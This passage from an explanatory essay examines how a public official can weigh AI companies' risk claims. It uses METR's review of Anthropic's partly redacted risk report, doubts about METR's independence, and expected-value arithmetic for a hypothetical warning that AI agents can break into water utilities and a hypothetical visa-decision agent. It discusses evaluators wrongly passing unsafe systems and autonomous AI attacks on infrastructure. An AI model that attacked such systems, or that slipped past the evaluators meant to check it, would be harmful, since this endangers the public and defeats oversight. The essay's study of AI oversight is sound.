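Even a small redaction can change what readers believe. Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, was less certain. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator from the private figures and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both phrases were true, but an official would probably react to them differently.

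In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued before the arrangement began that it could not work. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shared a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also thought that METR had too few people and that its access depended on Anthropic's goodwill. The last objection is the hardest to answer, because METR's access rests on a company's promise rather than on legal powers like those of bank supervisors.

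METR has since published findings that were awkward for Anthropic, which is evidence that it does not simply protect the company. METR's access could still affect what it chooses to investigate. An official can account for this by assuming a higher chance that the evaluator wrongly passes a bad system. If dependence on the company raised that chance from 10 to 30 percent, a pass would lift the estimate for the visa agent from 28 percent to 51 percent, rather than to 76 percent. Such a pass would still be useful, but much weaker evidence than one from a fully independent laboratory.

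An evaluator can help readers see which conclusions they can check and which they have to take on trust by disclosing where it relied on private material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report, lists the private material METR used, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tried to mark the conclusions that depended on such material.

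### Deciding what to do

An official cannot decide how to act from a probability alone. The usual rule is to prepare for a danger when the probability of the loss, multiplied by the loss that preparation would prevent, exceeds the cost of preparing.

Suppose an AI company warns that new agents can break into water utilities without human help. After discounting the warning, an official gives it a 28 percent chance of being true. The official also estimates that, if it is true, there is a 40 percent chance that somebody will attack the local utility within a few years, so the chance of a loss is about 11 percent. Separating the utility's control system from its office network would cost $4 million and would prevent $40 million of damage in an attack. The expected saving is about $4.5 million, so the work is worth doing even though the warning is probably false.

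Before the company made its claim, the official put the chance at 20 percent, and the expected saving was $3.2 million. Weak evidence from an interested party was enough to change the right decision because the decision was already close.

Buying the visa agent requires much more confidence. Suppose the ministry would gain $3 million if the claim were true and lose $18 million in wrong refusals, appeals and repairs if it were false. It would break even if the claim had an 18 ÷ 21, or 86 percent, chance of being true. After hearing the vendor's claim and seeing the agent pass one test, the official puts that chance at 76 percent, at which buying would lose about $2 million on average. If the agent passed a second independent test, the estimate would rise to 96 percent and the purchase would be worthwhile. Until then, the ministry could run the agent with an officer checking each decision,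 which would limit the loss and produce more evidence.

So the same official can reasonably spend money on a warning that is probably false and refuse to buy a product that probably works. These decisions are consistent, though critics may disagree, because the official is applying one standard to mistakes with different consequences.

The rule is less useful when the loss is enormous and the probability is mostly a guess. For a loss of $10 trillion, changing the estimated probability from one in a million to one in a thousand raises the justified spending from $10 million to $10 billion. The calculation should also include the costs of restrictions, such as the value of services people lose. Anthropic's customers, for example, lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days under the export controls.

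Cheap precautions avoid much of this difficulty. If changing default passwords costs the utility $100,000 and would stop an attack that does $20 million of damage, the change is worth making when the chance of such an attack exceeds 0.5 percent. Human hackers alone may make an attack that likely, so the utility can change its passwords without deciding whether to believe the AI company's warning.
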